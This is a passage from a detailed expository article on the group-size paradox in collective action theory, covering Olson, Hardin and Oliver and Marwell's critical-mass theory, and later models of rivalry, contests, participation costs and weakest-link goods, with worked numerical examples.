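Olson expected to find small groups in the top left-hand cell and large ones in the bottom right. In his long footnote, he dismissed the large privileged group at the bottom left as trivial. He said less about a large group in which k is 2, where only two of the thousand members have to act.

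Hardin's conclusion that group size does not matter, as the notes report it, is too strong if it covers every kind of good. When a fixed benefit is divided equally among the members, the subgroup must contain a certain fraction of them to cover the cost, so k rises in proportion to n. Small groups are therefore more likely to be privileged when the good is rival. When the good is jointly supplied, k depends on its cost and on how much individual members want it, neither of which depends on the number of members.

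Olson might have replied that organizing costs make even a small subgroup harder to assemble in a large group. He argued that those who come forward will want to keep bargaining with the rest until the burden is more widely shared, which adds to these costs. This is a fair point about a subgroup of 201, but it is weaker for a subgroup of two, who can split the cost without bargaining with the rest if they can find each other.

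A subgroup that could act may still fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its members face their own collective action problem and may resent the many outsiders who pay nothing. If two of the thousand members pay 10 each for the law, they gain 5 apiece, while each of the other 998 gains 15. If the two called it off to punish the rest, they would lose their own gain too. Because all the members are alike, any two could pay for the law, so everyone can hope that another pair will.

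### Why inequality helps

Hardin argued that differences between group members make collective action easier. Oliver and Marwell credit him with proving that the "efficacious subgroup", his name for the smallest subgroup that can profitably supply the good, is smaller when members are more unequal.

Suppose ten people would together gain 120 from a jointly supplied good that costs 60. If each gains 12, five of them would only break even, so it takes six to come out ahead. Suppose instead that the total is still 120, but one gains 40, another 30, a third 15 and the remaining seven 5 each. The two who gain most would get 70 between them, so they could profitably buy the good without anyone else. If a single member gained 65 and the other nine shared the remaining 55, the group would be privileged.

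The members who gain most from a good have an average gain at least as large as the whole group's. If six people with average gains can cover the cost, the six with the largest gains can too, and fewer may be enough. Inequality can therefore shrink the subgroup needed to cover the cost but cannot enlarge it, so long as the average gain stays the same.

This also assumes that the people who want the good most can afford it. If the member who would gain 40 has only 10 to spend, the group will have to turn to members who would gain less. Inequality in wealth helps when the rich members are also the ones who want the good most, and may hurt otherwise.

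Olson had already said that unequal groups are more likely to obtain a collective good, so Hardin was extending his work on this point. But the extension is awkward for the group-size thesis, because if success depends on the few members who gain the most, a large group with such members can do better than a small group without any. Oliver and Marwell built their theory of the critical mass on this possibility.

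### The shortfall that remains

Olson's best defence is that his critics rebutted only half of his argument. In the model with identical members, a pair provides 67% of the best total, a group of ten 18% and a group of a hundred 2%. These percentages are the same whether the good is jointly supplied or fully rival, because the best total is naw in both cases. Olson made the same point about jointly supplied goods in his footnote on the large privileged group.

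The loss to the members is substantial. With a jointly supplied good, members of a pair would need about 6% more of both private spending and the collective good to be as well off as if everyone gave the best amount. Members of a group of ten would need about 74% more, and members of a group of a hundred would need about five times what they have.

Whether this rescues the group-size thesis depends on how one reads it. Olson summed up his argument as "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". In the model, this is true if it means that larger groups achieve a smaller share of what they could have gained. If it means that they achieve less in total, it is true for rival goods but false for jointly supplied ones. For jointly supplied goods, the share falls only because the best possible total grows so quickly.

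For some purposes, only what a group achieves matters. A government choosing between two lobbies responds to the pressure each exerts, and it has no reason to discount the larger lobby's pressure because that lobby could have exerted far more. Olson wanted to explain why small industries defeat large numbers of consumers, and a shortfall that grows with group size does not explain that by itself. He would also need to show that the consumers' total effort is smaller than the industry's, which may well be true when each consumer has very little at stake.

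The shortfall matters more where a group needs some minimum amount of the good before it is useful. Chamberlin suggested that large and small groups may want different kinds of goods, so that a small group provides enough for its purposes while a large group does not. A footbridge may be enough for a village, while a city needs a bridge that can carry trucks. This would support much of Olson's thesis even if the larger group spent more. Chamberlin knew of no evidence either way, but thought the idea worth pursuing.

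Later laboratory evidence casts some doubt on the shortfall itself. Isaac, Walker and Williams ran experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, in which each person could contribute to a good that benefited everyone in the group. The groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than the groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson and the 1974 models. The result held when they repeated the experiments.

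In experiments of this type, a contribution usually returns less to the contributor than it costs, as with Kim's $10 for the irrigation system. People who cared only about their own money would give nothing in a group of any size, so the experimenters were measuring generosity, confusion or hope that others would reciprocate, none of which appears in Chamberlin's model. The finding does not change the algebra, but it does suggest that motives beyond people's own material gain need not weaken as the group grows, and that Olson's defence relies on narrow rationality more than the formula alone indicates.

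## Oliver and Marwell's theory of the critical mass

Oliver and Marwell use the term "critical mass" for what Hardin called the efficacious subgroup. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of fuel needed in one place to sustain a chain reaction. Activists and fund-raisers already used it for the number of people or the sum of money needed to draw others in, as Oliver and Marwell note in *The critical mass and the problem of collective action*, the opening chapter of their 1993 book.

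Oliver and colleagues gave the critical mass two roles. Sometimes its members supply the good and everyone else benefits without contributing. In 1954, for instance, a few willing plaintiffs and lawyers from the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, won the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Other goods require mass action, as in the Montgomery bus boycott, so the critical mass has to get many more people to join. Which role it plays depends largely on how much each extra contribution achieves.

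In the theory, people decide one at a time. Each knows how much the others have given so far, and gives if the personal benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Real people rarely take turns or have such complete information, but these assumptions make it possible to see whether one person's contribution makes the next person more or less willing to give.

### Production functions

A production function is the relation between total contributions and the amount of the good they yield. The 1985 paper illustrates it with a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would cost each owner an average of $20,000 in property value. If the owners spend $100,000 on a lawyer, they will certainly save the school, and smaller sums give them some chance of success. The production function specifies the chance of success for each sum.

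An owner gains by giving one more dollar if

V × P′(r) > 1

where V is what the school is worth to that owner, r is the total given so far, and P′(r) is the increase in the chance of success from one more dollar. The number of other owners does not appear in the condition, because the good is jointly supplied.

If the production function is linear, every dollar adds the same amount to the chance of success, say 1/100,000. A dollar contributed is then worth 20 cents to an owner with $20,000 at stake, so that owner will give nothing, however much the neighbours have given. An owner with more than $100,000 at stake would give as much as possible. The irrigation system was also linear, since each $10 added $8 to Kim's crop no matter how many farmers had already paid. Oliver and colleagues thought linear production functions were uncommon in collective action, although many writers had implicitly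 assumed them.

The function can curve for several reasons. *The dynamics of production functions*, another chapter of the 1993 book, treats it as combining three relations: between people's costs and what they contribute, between contributions and the amount of the good, and between the amount of the good and its value to people. A thirtieth computer terminal may cost as much as the first and work just as well, but be worth much less to a department that already has twenty-nine.

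### When early gifts achieve the most

A production function is decelerating if each contribution adds less than the one before. Oliver and colleagues give the example of residents of a middle-class district who phone city hall about a pothole. The first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, and later calls add less and less. The last two columns of the table show what each call is worth to a resident who values the repair at $10 and to one who values it at $50.

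| Call | Chance of repair | Worth at $10 | Worth at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Second | 70% | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Third | 80% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Fourth | 85% | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Fifth | 88% | $0.30 | $1.50 |

Suppose a call takes $2 worth of time and nobody calls more than once. If every resident values the repair at $10, two of them call and the rest free-ride. The district gets a good chance of a repair, but nobody else will call to make it more certain.

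If residents differ, the result depends on who calls first. Suppose two residents value the repair at $50 and all the others at $10. If the two keen residents call first, the chance reaches 70% and the calls stop, because a third call is worth only $1 to anyone else. If two of the others call first, the keen residents will still make the third and fourth calls, and the chance reaches 85%. The group therefore gets most when its least interested members go first, contrary to what one would expect. In computer simulations, Oliver and colleagues found that total contributions were as much as 20–30% lower when the most interested people went first than when they went last. Fund-raisers can get around this by having a wealthy donor promise to match small gifts, which makes the small donors go first.

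Order matters less when the curve flattens very quickly, because far more people are then willing to contribute than the good requires. Suppose the first $10,000 spent on the lawyer gives the school a 90% chance, and the next $10,000 raises it to only 92%. Anyone with more than $11,111 at stake would gain by helping to pay the first sum, but only someone with more than $500,000 at stake would gain by helping with the second. In a case Oliver and colleagues worked out, the owners' stakes vary around the average of $20,000, and about 630 of the 1,000 owners are willing to help with the first $10,000 but none with the second. If each has $2,000 to spare, five of them can pay the whole first sum while the other 625 free ride. All 630 may wait for someone else to pay, but Oliver and colleagues expected this to block action less often than economists did.

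### When early gifts achieve little

With an accelerating production function, each contribution achieves more than the one before. In a poor district with little political influence, 20 calls about a pothole might give only a 1% chance of a repair and 40 calls a 10% chance, but 60 calls might worry city officials enough to raise the chance to 90%.

Suppose the repair is worth $100 to each resident and a call still costs $2. On average, each of the first 20 calls is worth 5 cents to the caller, each of the next 20 is worth 45 cents, and each of the last 20 is worth $4. Any resident would make one of the last 20 calls, but nobody will make one of the first 40, so nobody calls. Sixty calls would have cost $120 in total and given each resident a chance of getting the repair worth $90.

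The main obstacle here is getting enough residents to make the first calls. Free riding matters less, because residents become more willing to call when others have called. If enough people start, more and more of the others find it worthwhile to join, until the good is certain. Oliver and colleagues believed that demonstrations and revolutions work this way, which would explain why they are rare but spread quickly once they begin.

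A group can get started if some members care far more than the rest. To make one of the first 20 calls, a resident would have to value the repair at more than $4,000. If all the residents value the repair equally, they would all have to value it that highly for anyone to make those calls.

Wealth also helps, because a large gift reaches the steeper part of the curve. A richer person may therefore act first despite caring much less about the school. On one of the accelerating curves in the 1985 paper, a gift of $10,000 raises the school's chance by 1.56 percentage points, while $80,000 raises it by 56 points. An owner with only $10,000 to give would need more than $641,000 at stake to gain by giving it, while one who could give $80,000 would need only about $143,000 at stake.

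Someone with an ordinary stake may also contribute first in the hope that others will follow. Oliver and colleagues imagine an owner named Jones, who has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to give. The gift's direct effect on the school's chance of survival is worth only $468 to Jones. But if it leads others to give the remaining $90,000, the school is safe and Jones gains a net $20,000. To be sure of this, Jones would have to know the stakes and savings of everyone in the neighbourhood, and how each would react to the others' gifts.

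Under an all-or-none agreement, nobody has to guess what the others will contribute. Each person promises to contribute on condition that the others do, and everyone gets their money back if anybody fails to pay. If pledges reach $100,000, a person pledging $10,000 gains if their stake is above $10,000. If pledges reach only $80,000, the stake has to be above $17,857, and Jones's still is. Wildcat strikes often involve an unspoken agreement of this kind, since workers can go back to their jobs if too few walk out with them.

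Someone still has to arrange the agreement among members of a critical mass. *Homophily, networks, and critical mass* argues that the theory still needs to explain how such a group forms, and seeks an explanation in local coalitions, network structure and people's tendency to associate with others like themselves.

Many goods have an S-shaped production function, which accelerates at first and decelerates later. Oliver and colleagues expected the most interested members to make the first contributions, when returns are low, and the less interested to join while returns are high. The less interested stop giving as returns fall. By then the most interested have already given what they can, so the group produces less than the maximum amount of the good.

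Oliver and Marwell's *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* describes later work by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn that matched these curves to well-known games. The prisoner's dilemma that Kim faces occurs only in a fairly small range of cases, with linear production functions. Accelerating functions produce assurance games, in which people want to contribute if enough others will. Decelerating functions produce games of chicken, in which each person would rather leave the job to others but would do it if nobody else did.

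### Why a larger group is more likely to contain a critical mass

A critical mass can be very small. Oliver and colleagues repeat Hardin's true story of an industrialist who was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions for a tax change worth $15 million to him. Other people stood to gain $150 million, but their gains did not affect his calculation. Oliver and Marwell argued in 1988 that a larger group is more likely to include someone like him.

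Their example is the fee for connecting a computer centre to BITNET, an early international network. One user has to pay the whole fee from his or her own research funds, and one user in a hundred has both the money and enough interest to do it. If users are distributed among centres at random, the chance that a centre with n users has at least one such person is

1 − 0.99^n

| Users | Expected number who would pay | Chance of at least one |
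|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Nearly 1 |

The formula gives the chance that a centre has someone willing to pay, but it does not predict whether that person will pay when nine others might do so instead.

Group size matters most for goods of moderate cost. If a good is so expensive that nobody would pay for it, adding more people of the same kind does not help. If it is very cheap, even a small group will include someone who provides it. When the electricity fails, for example, somebody nearly always calls the power company, whether the failure affects a street or a whole town. More people call when the whole town loses power, although they may be a smaller proportion of those affected.

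The example also assumes the fee is the same for every centre. If the fee rises with the number of users, a smaller share of users can afford it at a large centre. Suppose only one user in a thousand would pay the higher fee at a centre with 100 users. The chance that the centre has such a user is then about 0.1, the same as for a centre with ten users and the lower fee.

Large groups are at a clear disadvantage when a good is fully rival. A $500 terminal shared by a whole department gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten, but only a hundredth in a department of a hundred. A person would buy one only if they valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or more than $50,000 in the large one. Oliver and Marwell concluded that, for partly rival goods, a larger group is more likely to do better if the cost rises slowly with group size and if a few members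 can give much more than the rest.

### Fewer donors in a larger group

Oliver and Marwell argued that a larger group is more likely than a small one to have enough contributors, and may also need fewer of them. Suppose computer users want a software package that costs $125, and the average user would give $5. If every user would give exactly $5, it takes 25 donors, regardless of the group's size. If some would give more than others, an organizer can start with the most generous, and a larger group has more of those, so it can reach $125 with fewer donors.

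The paper compares two ways in which gifts might vary. In a normal distribution, they spread evenly above and below $5. In a lognormal distribution, most people would give less than $5 and a few would give much more. These are the smallest numbers of donors who could raise $125:

| Willingness to give | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives $5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
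| Normal distribution | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Lognormal distribution | 15 | 9 | 7 |

In the normal group of 100, one person gives $8, six give $7, twelve give $6 and one supplies the last $3. In the lognormal group of 10,000, the largest donor gives $22 and the next four give between $19 and $21.

The paper gives both distributions a standard deviation of $1, meaning that gifts typically differ from the average by about that much. But the lognormal figures in the paper have a standard deviation of about $2.25. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of skew, a few people giving far more than the rest, with the effect of a wider spread. Applying the paper's method to the two missing combinations separates them:

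| Distribution | Standard deviation | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $1 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Lognormal | $1 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Normal | $2.25 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Lognormal | About $2.25 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

Skew hardly matters when the standard deviation is $1. The wider spread accounts for the whole difference in the group of 100 and for most of it in the larger groups. Skew accounts for the rest, lowering the number of donors by three in each of the larger groups when the spread is wide. The error does not affect the main conclusion, because in all four rows the number of donors falls as the group grows.

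These numbers depend on someone being able to identify the most generous users and collect from them first. They also depend on each person giving the same amount regardless of what others give. If users instead give less when others give, as in Chamberlin's model, it may take more donors.

A small group may also lack the money. Twenty users who would give $5 each can raise at most $100. A group of 10,000 could raise $50,000 and needs only 0.25% of it.

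### How organizers find the critical mass

The members of a critical mass must be able to reach one another. Oliver and Marwell observed that if friendships in a large city were random, the five people willing to give $1 million each to a geology museum would probably never meet. In practice, very rich people tend to know one another, and the people in the path of a planned expressway are neighbours. Olson had argued that small groups can organize more easily. Oliver and Marwell replied that the important connections are those between likely contributors, who may be few even when the interest group is huge.

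Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, simulated how an organizer might recruit contributors. They imagined a city that has ordered its employees to live within its limits. The 400 who live outside want an exemption, and one of them tries to arrange an all-or-none agreement to campaign for it. This organizer can approach only acquaintances and pays a fixed cost for each person who joins.

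The simulations varied three features of the group's network:

- Density is the number of ties between members as a fraction of all the ties there could be.
- Centralization is how far those ties belong to a few well-connected people. The paper defines it as the standard deviation of the number of ties per member. The simulations use a closely related measure, the gap between the most common number of ties and the largest number that any member is likely to have.
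- The cost of contact is what the organizer pays to bring in each contributor.

The campaign is certain to succeed if gifts add up to 1 unit. A smaller total, t, gives a t^1.2 chance of success, so the production function accelerates slightly. The average employee has 0.06 to give and values the exemption at 0.15. If all employees are alike, an organizer needs at least eight contributors. Together, eight people give 0.48, which yields a 41% chance of success. That chance is worth 0.062 to each of them, slightly more than the 0.06 each gives. With only seven contributors, each would give more than their expected benefit. It takes 17 contributors to make success certain.

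The most common number of ties per member ranged from one to ten, and the cost of contact from 0.001 to 0.010. At the highest cost, an organizer with 0.06 to spend can bring in only six people, which is too few for any agreement. Marwell and colleagues calculated the results for groups whose members had the same resources and interests, then simulated 2,794 groups in which these varied:

| Type of group | Certain success | Some chance of success | Failure |
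|---|---|---|---|
| Members alike in every way | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Members differ only in number of ties | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| Members also differ in resources and interest | 19% | 31% | 50% |

Denser networks and contacts that took fewer resources helped collective action, as expected. Marwell and colleagues were surprised to find that centralization always helped too. If everyone has ten ties, nobody can reach the 17 people needed for certain success. If many of the ties belong to one person, such as the only employee who sits on the local school board, that person may reach enough people, and the group needs only one organizer even though its other members have fewer ties.

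A further reason is what Marwell and colleagues call selectivity. An organizer who can contact only a few people will choose those likely to give the most, and a larger circle of acquaintances probably includes more big donors. In the software example's lognormal group of 10,000, the seven donors give an average of about $18 each, while the average user would give $5.

Selectivity also explains why expensive contact does less harm in unequal groups, since an organizer who knows two or three very large donors does not need to contact many people. When members had the same resources and interests, the cost of contact was the strongest of the three influences. Its effect on a common scale was −0.78, against 0.22 for density and 0.27 for centralization. In the simulated groups, where resources and interests varied, the figures were −0.29 for cost, 0.56 for density and 0.45 for centralization.

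Centralization is risky because the best-connected person may not care about the good. The positive effect of centralization weakened from 0.51 to 0.39 as members' interests became more unequal.

As Cook and Karp point out, this result depends partly on the numbers that Marwell and colleagues chose. The typical member never knew enough people to be sure of success, so concentrating the ties was bound to help. Organizers in the model also know in advance what everyone would give, so no campaign fails after it starts. Without this information, an organizer would have to approach acquaintances at random.

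Every simulated group had 400 members, so the simulations do not compare groups of different sizes. But the paper gives a reason why a larger size might help, using the same formula as the BITNET example. If each member has a 1% chance of being able to organize a successful campaign, a group of 400 has a 98% chance of containing at least one such person, while a group of 40 has a 33% chance.

### How much the results depend on assumptions

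The theory's predictions can change with seemingly minor details. In their retrospective article, Oliver and Marwell give the example of a rich person with only a mild interest in the good. In their own models, this person can give a small part of their wealth. Other researchers, including Kim and Bearman, assumed that people must give everything or nothing, in which case the rich person gives nothing. In models of that kind, unequal resources often hurt collective action. Oliver and Marwell think the all-or-nothing assumption suits movements that require recruits to give up their possessions, but that partial giving is more common.

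They also acknowledge that the models lack detailed empirical support. Susanne Lohmann used data on protests in Leipzig to dispute the importance of highly committed people at the start. She found that protest accelerated when moderates joined early.

In *Unfinished business*, the last chapter of their 1993 book, Oliver and Marwell conclude that group size has no consistent effect, positive or negative, on collective action. In the retrospective, they say more broadly that "there are no general principles of collective action". To predict what a group will do, one has to know the cost of the good, its production function, and how interest and resources vary among the members.

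### What they grant Olson

Oliver and Marwell accept much of Olson's argument. They agree with his logic for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users, though they think few collective goods are like this. They also agree that people who weigh costs against benefits will not make contributions too small to have a noticeable effect. But they reject his claim that in a large group, one person's contribution generally makes no noticeable difference.

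They also agree that collective action almost never consists of tiny gifts from thousands of isolated people. Small gifts can add up if somebody organizes them. A few committed members may pay for a mass mailing or plan a march, which makes it easy and satisfying for others to send a little money or turn up for an afternoon. A larger group has more people who might respond, but it still needs someone to do the organizing.

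Oliver and Marwell expect a group whose members all have equally little money and interest to fail, whether it is large or small, because nobody will begin. In the BITNET example, if no user would pay the fee, the chance of finding one who will among n users is 1 − 1^n, which is zero for any n.

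## What decides whether a larger group provides less

Olson's thesis holds when members divide a fixed benefit and fails when a good costs the same to provide and works equally well for any number of people. Most goods fall between these extremes, and whether a larger group provides more or less of them depends on how rival the good is, how much the members differ, what they must give up to contribute and how their contributions combine.

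### Partial rivalry

Suppose a good is worth v to someone who has it alone and v/n^b to each member of a group of n, where b measures rivalry. If b is 0, sharing the good doesn't reduce anyone's benefit. If b is 1, the members split a fixed benefit. If b is 0.5, each member's benefit halves when the group quadruples.

A member would pay the whole cost c alone if v/n^b is greater than c, which means that the group has fewer than (v/c)^(1/b) members. With v at 100 and c at 20, the results are:

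| Rivalry (b) | Each member's benefit in a group of 100 | Group sizes at which a member would pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fewer than 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Fewer than 25 |
| 0.25 | 32 | Fewer than 625 |
| 0.1 | 63 | Fewer than about 9.8 million |
| 0 | 100 | Any |

If the good is at all rival, a group of equals can grow so large that no member would provide it alone. But when rivalry is slight, few real groups would reach that size.

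With rivalry, the quantity each member gets to use can also rise at first as a group grows and then fall. In the earlier version of Chamberlin's model, where each member has an income of 10 and can give any amount, this quantity is largest in a group of (1 − b)/b members. If b is 0.1, it rises from 5 for a person alone to 7.2 in a group of nine, then falls back to 5 at about a thousand members and to 2.5 at a million.

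Bergstrom and Goodman (1973), in *Private Demands for Public Goods*, estimated rivalry in city services using data from cities of more than 10,000 people. They assumed that each city provides what its median citizen prefers, and found that residents seem to care about the amount of a service per head, which puts b near 1. Reiter and Weichenrieder, in *Are Public Goods Public?*, report that most later studies also reject economies of scale in local services, but they find serious problems with the methods. These estimates may not apply to lobbying, because an additional firm that benefits from a tariff reduces the benefit to other firms much less than an additional family at a crowded swimming pool reduces the benefit to other families.

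### Unequal interests against rivalry

The table above assumes equal members. If members differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with an exceptional interest in the good, but rivalry reduces what that person would get from it. A simple calculation, not taken from the works discussed here, shows which effect is stronger.

Suppose people's interests in the good follow a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of people with an interest above x is (m/x)^k. Here m is the smallest interest anyone has, and k (unrelated to Hardin's k) is lower when a few people have extreme interests. In a group of n, about one person has an interest above x when n(m/x)^k equals 1. The largest interest in the group is therefore roughly m × n^(1/k). Rivalry divides this by n^b, so the largest benefit that any member would receive grows roughly as

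n^(1/k − b)

Larger groups are more likely to be privileged if 1/k is greater than b, and less likely if 1/k is less than b. The next table gives the chance that at least one member would pay 20 alone when b is 0.5. The average interest is 15 in both columns.

| Members | Very unequal interests (k = 1.5) | Less unequal interests (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
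| 100,000 | 89% | 0.04% |

Olson's argument and Oliver and Marwell's are both special cases of this condition. Olson's holds when members have equal interests. Nobody's interest then stands out however large the group, so 1/k is effectively zero and any rivalry favours small groups. Oliver and Marwell's holds when there is no rivalry, because b is then zero and any Pareto tail favours large groups. With full rivalry, a larger group does better only if k is below 1, which requires interests so unequal that one member could have a substantial share of the total even in a group of millions.

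The shape of the distribution also matters. Oliver and Marwell's software example used normal and lognormal distributions, in which the largest value grows more slowly than any power of n. Even slight rivalry would eventually outweigh that growth, though perhaps only in very large groups. The calculation also assumes that newcomers are as likely as existing members to have a strong interest in the good. If a group adds only people with little interest, they increase crowding without giving anyone more reason to contribute.

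### Competing groups and rising costs

Lobbies often oppose one another, and then a group needs to do more than its rivals. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled several groups competing for a prize. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize has a public part, P, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, M, which its N members divide equally:

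benefit per member = λP + (1 − λ)M/N

Here λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how public the prize is. Abortion rights, for example, are a public prize, while an extra $1 billion for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is a private one.

Esteban and Ray also changed the cost of effort. In Olson's argument, each extra dollar or hour costs the contributor as much as the one before. They let this marginal cost rise with effort and measured how quickly it rises by its elasticity, α. If α is 1, a person who doubles their effort finds that one more unit costs twice as much as before. Adding members improves a group's chance of winning if

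θ > 1 − α

where θ is the public part's share of what each member would receive. If α is above 1, the condition holds even for a purely private prize.

To see why, suppose a group competing for a private prize doubles in size. Each member's share of the prize halves, so members cut their effort until the last unit costs them half as much. If α is 1, they halve their effort, and the group's total stays the same because there are twice as many of them. If α is 2, cutting effort by 29% is enough, so the total rises by about 41%. If α is 0.5, they have to cut effort by 75%, and the total halves. These figures leave out how rivals react. Solving the full model for a group of 40 against a group of 10 gives the larger group these chances of winning:

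| Elasticity of marginal cost (α) | Purely private prize | Purely public prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 72% |

Most prizes are partly public and partly private. Suppose the public part is worth 10 to every member and the private part 1,000 in total. The public part makes up 9% of each member's benefit in a group of ten but 91% in a group of a thousand, because each member's share of the private part shrinks as the group grows. Once a group is large enough, further growth therefore helps it, provided the prize has some public part and marginal costs rise at all.

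Esteban and Ray expected the marginal cost of contributing to rise steeply when people give time, since there are only 24 hours in a day. It may rise more slowly when people give money, especially if they can borrow easily. Poorer people tend to give time and find it harder to borrow, so contests over welfare or job training should involve large groups. Richer people and firms tend to give money, so lobbies for tariffs and tax cuts should be narrow. This argument is consistent with Olson's business lobbies but implies that they are not typical of all politics.

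A large group can win more often than a small one and still leave each member with less. If α is 2 and the groups compete for a private prize of 1,000, the group of 40 wins 61% of the time, but each member's expected share is only about 15, compared with about 39 in the group of ten. Esteban and Ray proved that members' expected gains, after subtracting the cost of effort, always fall with group size for a purely private prize and rise for a purely public one.

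The model assumes that each group divides the private part of the prize equally among its members. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda instead let each group choose how to share it, without knowing its rivals' rules. The larger group then always has the better chance of winning unless the prize is purely private. The group with the lower chance chooses a rule that gives its members stronger incentives, but it is still less likely to win.

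A larger group may also achieve more with the same total effort. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, compare 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours with 100,000 demonstrating for one. The total effort is the same, but the larger crowd may get more press attention. They show that Esteban and Ray's rising costs have the same effect as two features combined: a given total effort achieves more when more people share it, and extra effort by the same people brings diminishing returns. Size helps only if the larger crowd's advantage outweighs the diminishing returns.

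Mayoral and Ray (2022) tested a related theory using data on violent conflicts involving ethnic groups around the world. As they predicted, groups fighting over private prizes such as oil tended to be small, and groups fighting over public ones such as civil rights tended to be large. This result is about which groups end up in conflict, so it is only indirect evidence about which groups win.

### The cost of taking part

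In Esteban and Ray's model, the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so every member does something. Real contributors usually face a fixed cost, such as the time spent finding out about a campaign and getting to a meeting. In *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) confirmed that Esteban and Ray's results hold for an ordinary collective good with no competing group, then added a small fixed cost of participation. With this cost, large groups fail to provide the good if it is sufficiently rival, as Olson claimed.

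In the contest between 40 people and ten, with α at 2 and a private prize of 1,000, a member of the smaller group gains about 1.7 from making an effort when everyone else does, after subtracting the cost of that effort. A member of the larger group gains only about 0.10. A fixed cost as small as 0.20 would be enough to make each of the 40 prefer to stay at home while the others took part, but it would hardly matter to the ten.

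Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, showed that if contributing has a fixed cost, a large enough group will not provide a good for which the benefit per person from a fixed total of contributions falls towards zero as the group grows. This includes goods with little rivalry, which Pecorino and Temimi had thought large groups would still provide. Each member of a large group may enjoy a great deal of such a good, but would enjoy almost as much without contributing, and the difference eventually becomes too small to cover any fixed cost.

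This is a strong result in Olson's favour, since v/n^b falls towards zero whenever b is above 0. But it holds only for "sufficiently large" groups, and if rivalry is slight, that may mean groups larger than any that exist. The result does not apply to a good whose benefit per person levels off above zero.

Population growth can also discourage contributions by giving people more attractive things to buy. Pecorino (2009), in *Monopolistic Competition, Growth and Public Good Provision*, modelled an economy in which a larger population has a wider range of private products, so each dollar given to the collective good means giving up something more valuable. In this model, provision falls as the population grows, even for a fully joint good, which reverses Chamberlin's result.

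### When a minimum number must contribute

Some goods, such as a successful petition, require a minimum number of participants. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2023) studied a group of n people who each gain v if at least m of them take part. Each person's cost of taking part is private and varies at random between zero and some maximum. They found that, as n grows, the chance of success approaches 100% if m rises more slowly than n^(2/3). If m rises faster, the chance drops to zero once the group passes a certain size.

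The exponent follows from a rough argument. People take part only if their cost is less than v times the chance that their participation is decisive. When about m people take part, that chance is roughly 0.4/√m, so the number of people with costs low enough to join is proportional to n/√m. Since m cannot exceed this number, m^(3/2) can grow no faster than n, and m can grow no faster than n^(2/3).

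As a group grows from a thousand to a million members, n^(2/3) rises only from 100 to 10,000. A petition that always needs 500 signatures therefore becomes easier to complete as the group grows, while one that needs signatures from 5% of members eventually fails. Battaglini and Palfrey add that an organization can ask for volunteers and call on them only if enough come forward. Without coercion or payments, this method does not change the eventual outcome as the group grows indefinitely, but it makes the chance of success fall much more slowly.

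The favourable result depends on people having different costs, because a larger group then includes more people who can contribute at almost no cost. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña gave everyone the same cost, required a fixed number of contributors (two or more), and assumed that all members are equally likely to contribute. In the best outcome consistent with these assumptions, both the chance of success and the members' expected gains fall as the group grows.

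### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

So far, one person's contribution has been a substitute for another's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions can combine in other ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the distinction with the walls of a city:

- The sum matters if the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's total work.
- The smallest contribution matters if attackers will cross the wall at its lowest point. This is a weakest-link good.
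- The largest contribution matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one keeps attackers out. This is a best-shot good.

Varian's model leaves out income effects, so when the outcome depends on the sum of contributions, adding identical members does not change the total. If members' costs differ, only the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes. A larger group is likely to include someone with a lower cost, which raises the total.

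With a weakest-link good, such as a wall that protects only as well as its lowest stretch, members have no temptation to free ride, because anyone who builds a low stretch reduces their own protection along with everyone else's. Nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest stretch either, so identical members could settle at any height up to the one they would all prefer. Varian considers that preferred height the likely outcome, since it is better for everyone than the lower ones. It is also the best height for the group as a whole, so this outcome avoids the shortfall Olson predicted, whatever the group's size.

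Differences between members are a greater problem, because the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the height of the wall. If one person in a hundred would neglect their stretch, the chance that nobody in a group of n does so is 0.99^n, which is 90% for a group of ten, 37% for a group of a hundred and almost zero for a group of a thousand. Such differences helped large groups in the BITNET example because one willing payer was enough, but here one unwilling builder is enough to spoil the wall, unless a neighbour builds that stretch as well as their own.

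For a best-shot good, such as the discovery of a cure, one member again does all the work in Varian's model. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally well placed to do it. But free riding is most tempting here, because the second-best effort adds nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared types of good, not group sizes, in experiments where people moved one after another. As they expected, they found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

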